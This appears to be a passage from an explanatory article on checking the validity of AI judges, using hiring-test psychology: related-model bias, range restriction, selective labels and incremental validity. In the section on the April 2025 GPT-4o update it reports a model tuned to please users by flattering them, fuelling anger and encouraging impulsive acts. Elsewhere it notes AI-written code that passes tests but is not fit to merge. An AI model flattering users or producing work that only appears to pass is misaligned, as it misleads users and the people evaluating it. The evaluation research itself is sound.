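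The researchers measured how much more often each judge picked its own student than the two judges did on average. For example, the score is 20 percent if each judge picks its own student in 60 percent of comparisons and the other judge's student in 40 percent. The pair GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6 percent with Mistral students and 27.9 percent with Qwen students. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4 and 21.9 percent, and GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero with both.

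The result for GPT-4o and Llama is hard to interpret because the score compares two judges with each other, not with a correct answer. Two judges with the same bias would also score zero. A high score could partly reflect real quality that one judge recognises and the other misses. Li and colleagues examined this by having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style while keeping their content. The score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent for GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8 to 14.6 percent for Llama and Gemini. Style therefore explains part of the preference, but a good deal remains unexplained.

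Bias was generally higher when the judge was more closely related to the data generator. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the generators and Mistral as the student, the bias score was 23.6 percent when the generators were also the judges, 8.9 percent when the judges came from the same series, and 2.8 percent when they came from an older series by the same company. Training the student on the generator's preferences between pairs of answers, instead of on the generator's answers, reduced the score to 5.2 percent.

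The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, although a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the student 82.4 percent of the time. A judge can therefore favour a related policy without recognising it, and removing the policy's name leaves the bias in place. In a test against human choices, GPT-4's errors favoured its students by 17.8 percentage points. Telling GPT-4 about the problem in its prompt did not help (18.3 points), but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the figure to 7.3.

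A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, with an average correlation of .84, and a relationship remained after controlling for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows one cause, which is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones.

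Even a different kind of AI judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with specialised decision models and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The two kinds of judge also agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Ambiguous labels may explain some of this, but agreement between two AI judges is weak evidence that either is right.

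Data from outside the models offer more protection. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that judges' preference for their own summaries fell most after training on human-written data, and that mixing several AI sources helped only slightly more than using one. After this training, one small Llama judge chose each model's summaries almost exactly half the time. This could mean that the judge had become unbiased or that it could no longer tell good summaries from bad. Tasks with checkable answers can show which. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that researchers have already used such tasks to distinguish a judge's bias towards its own model family from cases where that family's answers are better.

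### User approval and the GPT-4o update

Approval from users avoids the problem of related models, but flattery can distort it. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's responses were geared towards pleasing users, which included flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

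OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

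Approval was a deficient criterion here because users gave it soon after reading a reply, before they could know whether the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Approval was probably also contaminated. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training reward, and the A/B tests then used the same kind of data to measure success. In the arithmetic above, agreeableness would be B, because training had increased it and the criterion rewarded it. The same risk arises when developers use votes from public chatbot arenas as a criterion.

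OpenAI published no figures, however, and described its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much the user ratings contributed. User ratings may still be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The expert testers were right to be uneasy about this update, but OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we cannot tell how well their impressions predict problems.

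SIOP recommends using several criteria, which makes the result less likely to depend on one deficient measure. OpenAI already had several but had no rule for when they disagreed, and it went with the most favourable numbers. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy directly and to blocking a release over behaviour problems even if the A/B tests look good. Neither change will show whether users who approve of a reply later come to harm, because measuring that requires following them for longer.

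### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests of computer code give a clear pass or fail, but code that passes may still not be ready to use. In a *Research Update* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. In 38 percent of attempts, it passed all the human-written tests. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not correctly do what the task required. METR estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

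That sample was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed both weaknesses. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR divided all acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the AI models' success rate was still 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

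The blinding was imperfect, because maintainers may have recognised the style of AI code or remembered the human changes. METR also told the maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests, since the maintainers could not run the tests themselves. This is contamination in the narrow sense, but it probably made them more lenient, in which case the true gap would be larger. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the size of the gap may not apply to newer agents, but the limits of the tests still matter to anyone who uses them as a criterion.

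Suppose a team validates two AI judges against test results on 200 code changes, of which 100 pass. Maintainers would accept 50 of the passing changes and none of the others. The first judge always agrees with the maintainers, so it rejects 50 changes that pass, and the team scores it as only 75 percent accurate. The second judge always predicts the test result, so it appears perfect, but it approves 50 changes that maintainers would reject. Because the tests miss problems that maintainers catch, a team that relied on the tests alone would choose the wrong judge.

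Whether the second judge's approvals are errors depends on how the code will be used. The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, which matters to almost any user. They rejected others for poor style or ignoring the project's standards, which may not matter in a script that someone runs once. The maintainers' verdicts are also opinions, and they turned down nearly a third of the human changes their projects had already accepted. A team that records functional faults and poor style separately can check a judge against the faults that matter for its purpose.

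Tests can also fail code that works. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions passed. Engineers judged inadequate coverage to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in an automated review. A team can look for both faults by asking developers to review a sample of cases where the judge and the tests disagree, without telling them which verdict is the judge's. The developers should also review some cases where the two agree, because both can miss the same bug.

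## Outcomes seen only for a selected few

Even a well-measured outcome can mislead if investigators see it only for some cases. An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them, and the people it hires tend to have better test scores than those it turns away. Similarly, developers who release only the outputs that an AI judge approves don't find out how the rejected ones would have performed.

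Suppose the online shop starts using its judge as a gate. The judge reads each draft reply, the customer receives the reply if it passes, and staff take over if it fails. In the invented figures for 1,000 conversations, the judge passed 800 replies, and 200 of those customers came back. The shop would still learn this, but it would not learn that 80 of the other 200 customers would have come back after the agent's reply, because they would never receive it. Every reply with a known outcome would have the same verdict, so the shop could not calculate a validity coefficient.

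When a judge gives numerical scores, the scores of the replies that pass still vary, but less than the scores of all the replies. This is range restriction, which *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines as a smaller standard deviation of test scores in the sample than in the applicant pool. It also occurs when developers choose among models. At Nubank, for example, a correlation between judge scores and A/B test results would cover only the versions of its agent that had passed the judges. Studies of reward models chosen for their high benchmark scores have the same weakness.

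### How selection lowers a correlation

When the score under study is also the score that selected the cases, the correlation among the selected cases is

r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

Here R is the correlation among all cases, and u is the standard deviation of the scores after selection divided by their standard deviation before selection.

The formula assumes that the average outcome rises with the score along a straight line, and that outcomes scatter equally around that line at every score. Selecting on the score then changes neither the line nor the scatter. If the outcome's variance is 1 before selection, the score explains R² of it and the scatter accounts for the other 1 − R². Selection changes the explained part to R²u² and leaves the scatter the same, so r² = R²u² / (R²u² + 1 − R²).

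For example, suppose a judge's scores correlate .50 with the outcome among all answers, and a developer releases only the top 10 percent. If the scores follow a normal distribution, u is about .41, and the correlation among released answers is

r = .5 × .41 / √(1 − .25 + .25 × .41²) = .23.

Releasing the top half would give a validity coefficient of .33. The judge is equally good in all three cases, but a team that looked only at the top tenth would measure a coefficient less than half its true value.

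The calculation also works backwards. If a team knows r and u, it can estimate the correlation among all answers:

R = r / √(r² + u²(1 − r²))

With r = .23 and u = .41, this returns .50. But the correction assumes that the same linear relationship holds at scores for which the team has no outcomes. A judge may separate terrible answers from the rest but not good answers from excellent ones. Its correlation among released answers would then be near zero and would stay there after correction, even though the judge is useful for filtering. Or a judge may rank most answers well but give low scores to correct refusals. The correction would then overstate its validity, and the team could not detect the error from the released answers.

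The correction also enlarges sampling error. Suppose a team finds a correlation of .10 in 100 released answers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.10 to .29. With u = .41, the corrected estimate is .24 and the interval runs from −.23 to .59, so the judge could be anything from harmful to excellent.

### When another score made the selection

A team often wants to test a new judge on outputs that an old judge selected. Psychologists call this indirect range restriction. How much it lowers the new judge's coefficient depends on how closely the two judges agree and on how well the old one predicts the outcome. If c is the correlation between the judges and k = 1 − u², with u measured on the old judge's scores, then

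r_new = (R_new − c × R_old × k) / √((1 − c²k)(1 − R_old²k)).

Suppose both judges correlate .50 with the outcome among all outputs, and the old judge releases its top 10 percent.

| Correlation between the two judges | Spread of the new judge's scores after selection (1 = unchanged) | New judge's correlation with the outcome among released outputs |
|---|---|---|
| .00 | 1.00 | .56 |
| .50 | .89 | .37 |
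| .70 | .77 | .31 |
| .90 | .57 | .25 |

When the judges are unrelated, selecting outputs with the old one removes some variation in outcomes that the new one could not have predicted, so the new judge's coefficient rises. When they correlate .50, the new judge's scores keep 89 percent of their spread, but its coefficient still falls from .50 to .37. The old judge's coefficient falls to .23. The old judge therefore looks worse on released outputs than every replacement in the table, although all of them are equally good. A team that repeatedly tested replacements this way could keep switching judges without getting a better one.

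Selection on a combination of scores can even reverse the sign of the correlation between one score and the outcome. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* simulated university admissions with a test that was uncorrelated with completing a degree when everyone was admitted. When the university admitted only the top 10 percent on the sum of four predictors, including the test, the correlation became strongly negative. Students with low test scores could get in only if they did very well on the other predictors, some of which did predict completion.

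An AI developer would see the same effect if it added a judge's score to the score from a second, independent check and released the top tenth of answers. Suppose the second check correlates .40 with the outcome. Among released answers, a judge whose scores are unrelated to the outcome would then show a correlation of about −.22, and a judge with a true correlation of .40 would show only about .10. A correlation near zero among released answers can therefore come from a judge that helped to select them well.

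### The dispute over correcting hiring tests

Psychologists agree on the correction formulas but disagree about what value of u to use for studies that never measured it. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of research on hiring methods gave both cognitive ability tests and structured interviews a validity of .51. These figures included upward corrections for range restriction and for unreliable measures of job performance. Sackett and colleagues argue that the correction for range restriction was often much too large. Their revised figures are .31 for ability tests and .42 for structured interviews, which makes structured interviews the best single predictor on their list.

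Sackett and colleagues object that earlier reviews corrected all studies using the average restriction from those that reported it, which were mostly predictive. Measuring restriction requires comparing employees' scores with those of applicants. Predictive studies test applicants and so may have both sets of scores, but concurrent studies test only people who already have the job. About 80 percent of the studies were concurrent. Employees in these studies had mostly got their jobs by means other than the test under study, so Sackett and colleagues expect that selection had usually narrowed their scores only a little.

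They therefore propose a "principle of conservative estimation", which is to make no correction without a sound basis for estimating the restriction. Oh, Le and Roth's main objection is that concurrent studies can also have substantial restriction under some conditions. Sackett and colleagues accept this, but reply that substantial restriction would require the test to correlate above .70 with whatever the employer used for hiring, and the employer to hire no more than about a tenth of applicants. They consider it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

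Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that this is an assumption, and that missing information about restriction does not show that there was none. They put the average u at about .70 for ability tests but above .90 for personality tests, so a single rule for all tests would be wrong. When applicant data are missing, they recommend using national figures for how much applicants' scores vary, adjusted downwards because applicants for one job vary less than applicants for all jobs. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, adds that employers select for ability even when they give no test, because they ask for educational qualifications and hold interviews, both of which are related to ability.

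The corrected value depends considerably on u. The formula for direct selection, only a rough guide here, raises .31 to .34 if u is .90 and to .42 if u is .70. There is not enough evidence to tell which u is closer to the truth. Estimates of u mostly come from the studies with applicant data that Sackett and colleagues consider unrepresentative. Oh and colleagues, however, cite older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar uncorrected coefficients, which would be surprising if restriction were much stronger in one kind of study. But applicants may also try harder on a test than employees do, and differences like this could hide an effect of restriction.

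Newer data suggest the original figure is too high for today's jobs in any case. Sackett and colleagues report that Griebe and others reviewed 113 studies from this century and found an average observed correlation of .16 between ability and job performance. After correction for range restriction and unreliable performance measures, the correlation was .23.

### Correcting an AI judge's coefficient

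If a team recorded outcomes for every output the judge scored, as the shop did before it introduced the gate, u is 1 and an observed coefficient of .13 should stay at .13. Correcting it with a value of u borrowed from elsewhere would inflate it to .21 if that value were .60, or to .30 if it were .41. This would repeat the mistake that Sackett and colleagues found in research on hiring.

Developers can usually measure the restriction directly instead of borrowing an estimate. An employer testing its current staff has no scores for the applicants it rejected years ago. An AI gate has to score an output before rejecting it, so a developer that keeps the scores can calculate their spread before and after selection. This is harder for judges that choose among whole models, because developers abandon many versions before anyone scores them, and it is unclear which of these belong in the candidate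 pool.

AI judges may also meet the conditions that Sackett and colleagues found implausible for employees. LLM judges often make the same errors, so a new judge's scores could well correlate above .70 with those of the judge it replaces. Selection can also be severe, since a system that samples 16 answers and returns the best one releases only about 6 percent of them. Oh and colleagues expected stronger restriction in studies of newer hiring tools, such as automated essay scoring, because these tools may overlap more with the methods used to select the employees. A team comparing AI judges therefore has good reason to measure restriction rather than assume it is small.

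If the correction is sound, the corrected correlation estimates how well the judge would predict outcomes among all outputs, which matters if the judge will filter all of them. If the judge will rank answers that have already passed another filter, the relevant correlation is the one among those answers, even if it is low.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

A wide range of cases can make a judge look more useful than it is. Suppose the shop's judge gives every reply about opening hours a 9 and every reply about a disputed refund a 4. Customers who ask about opening hours rarely come back, while those disputing a refund often do, so the judge's scores correlate well with the outcome across all conversations. But if the agent drafts four replies to one disputed refund, the judge gives them all the same score, which doesn't help in choosing between them.

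*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this difference on 5,000 prompts from the public site Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from versions of Meta's Llama models, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 100. The judge's scores correlated .47 with the reference scores when Landesberg pooled all the answers. The correlation fell to .27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which leaves only the differences between answers to the same prompt.

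The pooled correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

r = √(b₁b₂) × r_between + √(w₁w₂) × r_within

For the judge's scores, b₁ is the share of variance between prompts and w₁ is the share within prompts; b₂ and w₂ are the same shares for the reference scores. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. The correlation between prompt averages is therefore about .53, and the sum is .77 × .53 + .22 × .27 = .41 + .06. Best-of-n selection uses only the judge's ability to tell apart answers to the same prompt, which contributed only about .06 of the .47.

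Landesberg also calculated how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved:

recovery = (score of the judge's choice − score of a random choice) / (best available score − score of a random choice)

All three are average reference scores. Recovery was 21 percent, and the judge chose the best answer for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Ties lowered recovery, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67 percent of pairs. On 99 percent of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the final choice was partly random. With normally distributed scores and no ties, recovery would have equalled the within-prompt correlation of 27 percent, which suggests that removing ties alone would have raised recovery by only a few points. Adjusting the scores to the right level would not help either, since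 it leaves their order unchanged.

In one experiment, asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked much better than having it score them separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised overall recovery. But the judge also did well on pairs where its separate scores had tied, agreeing with the reference scores 78.5 percent of the time when those scores favoured one answer.

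The improvement did not carry over to a stricter test in which judges compared every possible pair of four answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini recovered 12.3 percent of the possible gain by comparing pairs and 26.2 percent by scoring each answer separately. GPT-5 recovered 68.6 percent by comparing pairs and 79.8 percent with separate scores. These results show that a team should test the exact procedure it plans to use, but the tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, too few to show that separate scores are generally better.

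### What the reference scores were

Landesberg's "oracle" labels are reference scores that came with an existing dataset, not human votes or records of what happened to users. The dataset is apparently the one that Landesberg and Narayan (2025) built in *Causal Judge Evaluation* from Chatbot Arena prompts and the same set of Llama models. In that study, GPT-5 produced the labels by scoring each answer.

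If so, the main result concerns agreement between AI scores. It is also unclear which model was the judge. Landesberg names as the judge the same version of GPT-5 that produced the labels in the earlier study, which would mean the experiment compared GPT-5 with itself. Landesberg and Narayan had used the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano. A weaker judge would fit the low recovery in the main experiment better, because GPT-5 recovered 79.8 percent in the small test. In a comparison of five judges, GPT-5.2 had by far the highest within-prompt correlation, .70, but it is also closely related to the model that probably produced the labels.

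However, the arithmetic does not depend on who produced the labels, and Landesberg found a similar but smaller gap with an outcome that could be checked. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, a judge's scores correlated .38 with correctness overall and .30 within problems, and recovery was 30 percent. Only 30 percent of the variance in correctness was between problems, so the pooled correlation was less misleading.

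Adding easy comparisons had a much larger effect. When Landesberg included the deliberately bad answers, the pooled correlation rose from .47 to .82 and recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four. This is the reverse of range restriction, and it means that a judge can have a high correlation on a benchmark that mixes good answers with obviously poor ones, yet be of little use to a developer whose model rarely writes such poor answers.

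The pooled correlation is still the better guide for some purposes. A company that wants to know which kinds of question its agent handles badly needs a judge that detects differences between prompts. But a team that relied on the pooled figure might wrongly reject a reward model for best-of-n selection, because reward models can rank the answers to each prompt well even when they are unreliable across prompts.

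### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

The formulas for range restriction require a record of the score used for selection, but human decision-makers often use information that nobody records. At a bail hearing, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant until trial may be influenced by how the defendant behaves in the room. Two defendants with identical files can therefore differ in risk, and the court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that person. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the term "selective labels" for data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.

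*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. When an AI system would have refused a loan that a loan officer approved, the company could check whether the system was right by seeing if the borrower repaid. When the system would have approved a loan that the officer refused, there was no repayment record, so the company couldn't tell whether the system was right to be more generous.

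Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the fact that some court judges release more defendants than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 120 fail to return. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 100 fail to return. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and the researchers remove the 100 ranked riskiest. If 40 of those 100 had failed to return, 80 failures remain among 800 releases. The algorithm has then done better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the comparison needs only outcomes the court had already recorded.

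The comparison is fair only if both judges hear similar cases, for example because the court assigns cases roughly at random. It also provides no evidence about the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) considers the related problem that experts may all decide certain cases the same way. If every court judge detains a certain kind of defendant, we cannot use differences in leniency to learn what those defendants would have done if released.

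### Finding the lenient judge for AI outputs

A single AI gate is an extreme case of this consistency. It applies the same threshold to every output, so there is no more lenient evaluator whose decisions could supply the missing outcomes. The developer has one advantage over the court, because the gate uses only the text it receives and its score is recorded, so nothing hidden influenced the selection. But no outputs below the threshold are released, so the developer has no outcomes there to check the gate against.

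Sometimes a developer uses different thresholds without planning an experiment. One product may release replies that score 6 or more while another requires 8, or a team may have raised the threshold in March. The outcomes of replies scoring 6 or 7 then show whether the stricter threshold prevents failures. But the two products may have different customers, and the model may also have changed in March, so these comparisons are weaker than comparisons between court judges who receive similar cases.

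Randomness within the system can provide better evidence. If a judge gives several answers the same top score and the system picks one at random, the released answer is a fair sample of the tied ones, so the team can test a second judge on these answers without the first judge's preferences distorting the comparison. Where it is safe, a developer can also release a small random share of rejected outputs to observe their outcomes.

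The shop could also run two judges side by side and assign conversations to them at random. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that shows how to compare the judges even though many outcomes stay unknown. Suppose each judge receives 1,000 conversations and passes 800 replies, and a reply fails if the customer comes back. Of the customers who receive these replies, 200 come back under judge A and 180 under judge B. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so about the same number of replies in each would have failed if the shop had sent them all. Judge B must therefore have stopped about 20 more failing replies than judge A, though nobody knows how many each one stopped.

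Old data are less conclusive about a judge that has never controlled any releases. Suppose the shop's present gate passed 800 replies, and 200 of the customers who received them came back, or 25 percent. A new judge would also have passed 800, including 60 that the present gate rejected. If 160 of the customers who received the other 740 came back, and the outcomes for the 60 are unknown, the new judge's return rate lies between 20 and 27.5 percent, so the shop cannot tell whether it would be an improvement. D'Amour shows that the width of such a range depends on how often the new system accepts what the old one refused, so a larger archive would not narrow it.

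All of these methods assume that a reply's outcome depends on whether it was released, not on which judge made the decision. Developers also have to record what happened after a rejection. If the system discards a draft and writes another, the customer's later behaviour reflects the second draft. If the log attached this outcome to the first draft, the judge would appear to have rejected a good reply whenever the replacement succeeded.

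When a computer can check the outcome, developers can avoid this problem by testing the rejected outputs too. They can run rejected code in an isolated test environment or compare a rejected answer with a known solution, whereas a court cannot find out whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. Testing the rejected outputs takes few resources and lets developers calculate the judge's coefficient for all outputs without a correction.

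## Whether a judge adds to cheaper measures

An AI judge that predicts an outcome well can still be a waste of money if the team already records something that predicts it equally well. The online shop's software logs whether the refund system returned an error, how many messages the customer sent and what the request was about. Psychologists use the term "incremental validity" for how much a new measure improves prediction when added to the existing ones.

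According to Chehbouni and colleagues, researchers commonly compare a judge with simpler metrics as evidence of convergent validity, where agreement with an existing metric supports the judge. Incremental validity is different because it requires the judge to add information that the simpler metric lacks. Close agreement between the two is a reason to doubt that it does, since the judge may have little left to add.

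### The added share of variance

Let y be the outcome, x the judge's score and b the baseline, meaning the cheaper measure. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that a set of measures explains when each has its best weight. Adding the judge to the baseline raises R² by

added R² = (r_yx − r_yb × r_xb)² / (1 − r_xb²)

where r_yx is the correlation between outcome and judge, and so on. To derive the formula, put all three measures on a scale with a variance of 1 and subtract from the judge's score the part that the baseline predicts. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r_xb², and its covariance with the outcome is r_yx − r_yb × r_xb. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives the share of the outcome that only the judge explains.

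For example, a judge correlates .40 with the outcome, and a baseline correlates .35 with the outcome and .70 with the judge. Alone, the judge explains 16 percent of the variance. Beside the baseline it adds

(.40 − .35 × .70)² / (1 − .70²) = .155² / .51 = .047,

or under 5 percent. The correlation between the best prediction and the outcome rises from .35 to .41. A judge that correlated only .25 with the outcome but was unrelated to the baseline would add 6.25 percent, so a team that already has the baseline should prefer it to the judge with the higher validity coefficient.

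Under this formula, a judge with no correlation with the outcome but the same .70 correlation with the baseline would still add 12 percent. Its weight would be negative, because subtracting its score removes some of the variation in the baseline that is unrelated to the outcome. Psychologists call this a suppressor effect. A team that finds a large added share should therefore check that the judge's weight is positive before concluding that high scores mean good answers.

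### The same test in different company

Research on hiring shows how much a test's added value depends on the other measures used. Sackett and colleagues, who gave the lower estimate for cognitive ability tests in the dispute over range restriction, calculated what an employer would lose by giving ability no weight in a battery of six tests. The other five were structured interviews, integrity tests, conscientiousness questionnaires, situational judgment tests and biodata (scored questions about an applicant's past).

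| | Validity of all six | Validity without ability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimates | .66 | .46 | .20 |
| Revised estimates | .61 | .56 | .05 |

In terms of variance, the ability test's contribution fell from about 22 percent to 6 percent, partly because its own validity was lower and partly because of the other tests in the battery. Ability and integrity tests have the same revised validity, .31, but their best weights in the battery are .23 for ability and .28 for integrity. Situational judgment tests have a validity of .26 on their own but a weight of −.13 in the battery. An employer who chose tests by their individual validities might buy one that is unnecessary given the other five.

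These figures combine averages from many separate reviews, so they may not fit any particular employer. But they show why a claim that a judge "adds" something is incomplete without a list of the measures already in use.

### Seven scores and one purchase

A judge that scores several qualities separately works as a small set of tests. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, tested such a judge on a Chinese matchmaking platform. Parents register for their adult children, and consultants sell them subscriptions costing from ¥469 for a month to ¥1,688 for a year. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored transcripts of their conversations on seven qualities, each from 1 to 5.

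In a pilot with 14 conversations, those that ended without a sale had a higher average score (2.70) than those that ended in one (2.48). But an AI agent handled ten of the conversations and made no sales, while human consultants handled the other four and made all three sales. The researchers had favoured successful conversations when picking the human ones and lively conversations when picking the AI ones. The AI agent scored well on remembering what parents had told it, so the comparison mostly reflected differences between the two kinds of seller. The researchers also had no payment records, and counted a sale when Claude's own annotation placed the parent in a serious discussion of price.

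The second phase removed both problems. It used 60 conversations, all with human consultants, and the platform's records showed that 25 of the parents had paid.

| Judge's score | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | .368 |
| Pacing (knowing when to advance or pause) | .354 |
| Empathy | .178 |
| Product accuracy | .156 |
| Handling objections | .143 |
| Consistency with the brand | .138 |
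| Remembering earlier messages | .018 |
| Total, original weights | .272 |
| Total, equal weights | .230 |
| Total, new weights | .351 |

Only the scores for needs and pacing remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven qualities. The original total did worse than either of them, and a total with truly equal weights did worse still. Chen and colleagues call the original total equally weighted, but it gave 20 percent of the weight to each of the first three qualities and as little as 5 percent to brand consistency.

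The new weights gave pacing 40 percent and memory nothing, which raised the total's correlation with purchases to .351, but pacing alone reached .354. In this sample, a judge that answered one question would have predicted purchases as well as the reweighted judge that answered seven. These differences are all uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for the best single score runs from about .13 to .57, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the total was reliably worse than its parts.

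The weights came from the pilot, where they produced a correlation of .607. The correlation fell to .351 on new conversations, and the drop is a fair measure of how much the pilot overstated the weights' performance. Chen and colleagues also repeatedly fitted weights to 45 of the 60 conversations and tested them on the other 15. The correlation averaged .294 with fitted weights and .179 with equal weights, and the fitted weights did better in three of four rounds. This is weak support for fitting the weights, because with only 15 test conversations per round the results varied widely (a standard deviation of about .4). Chen and colleagues call for a test on later conversations with the weights fixed in advance.

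The study also includes one real test of incremental validity, against the number of messages, which the platform can count for free. One extra point for pacing multiplied the odds of a purchase by 2.71 on its own and by 3.18 with the number of messages held constant. For finding out needs, the figures were 2.58 and 2.49. Both scores therefore helped predict purchases beyond what the number of messages could. But the sampling rules required at least eight messages from parents who did not pay and only five from those who did, which may have distorted the relation between the number of messages and purchase.

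The parent's own eagerness would be a harder baseline to beat. The judge read the whole transcript, including the parent's replies. A parent who already wants to buy will answer questions readily and turn down few offers, which makes any consultant look well paced. The transcripts may also have revealed the outcome, because half of the successful conversations showed trust problems after the purchase, so some must have continued past the payment. Scoring only the opening of each conversation, as Chen and colleagues suggest for future work, would keep the outcome from the judge and reduce the effect of the parent's eagerness.

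The correlations also depend on the mix of cases. Buyers made up 42 percent of the sample but only 319 of the platform's 59,316 conversations, about half a percent. If the gap in pacing scores between buyers and others stayed the same, the correlation would fall from .354 in the sample to about .06 across all conversations. The judge would still distinguish the two groups equally well. If scores are normally distributed, it would rate a buyer's conversation above a non-buyer's about 71 percent of the time in either case. The .354 is therefore not comparable with a coefficient from ordinary traffic, such as the shop's .13.

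The second phase provides no direct evidence about AI agents, because the platform had no payment labels for them. The team later rewrote its AI agent's instructions, and the pacing score rose from 1.60 in the pilot to 2.70, but they did not measure whether the agent sold more.

### Counting words

Answer length is the simplest baseline for a judge that reads text, and it is sometimes very hard to beat. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used pairs of outputs that researchers generated to differ in quality. The longer output was better in 99.3 percent of the comparisons, while human judges preferred the better output only 66.9 percent of the time. On such data, a judge that chose the better output 95 percent of the time would still do worse than a word count.

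The better response can also tend to be the shorter one. RewardBench's designers tried to keep length from giving away the answer by limiting the length of the better responses. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that always choosing the shorter response was then right for 59.7 percent of pairs. RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, presents each pair in three deliberately different styles, and a predictor using only surface features was right for just 54.7 percent. A team therefore has to calculate the length baseline on its own data.

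Judges also vary in how closely their scores track length. In the medical evaluations of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on one set of questions and up to 3.00 places higher in multi-turn conversations. *PIKA* (2025) found a weaker link for a reward model scoring five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Scores correlated .31 with length, and the longest answer scored highest for 30.8 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent by chance.

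Some benchmarks remove the effect of length from their scores. The length-controlled version of Arena-Hard-v2, which *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses, adds a term for relative length to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a model gets no credit for votes that length alone would predict. But in a set of news summaries that *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined, length correlated .79 with human quality scores, and adjusting a judge for length lowered its success at finding the best summaries from .52 to .43.

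The shop can test incremental validity without settling whether length is a legitimate sign of quality. It can first use word count alone to predict which customers will return, then measure how much adding the judge's scores improves the prediction. If the scores don't improve it, the shop can stop paying for the judge, even if the judge is right to prefer long replies.

### General capability

When a team uses judges to compare whole models, the obvious baseline is each model's general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a capability score from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and took the weighted sum that varied most across 26 chat models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the benchmark results.

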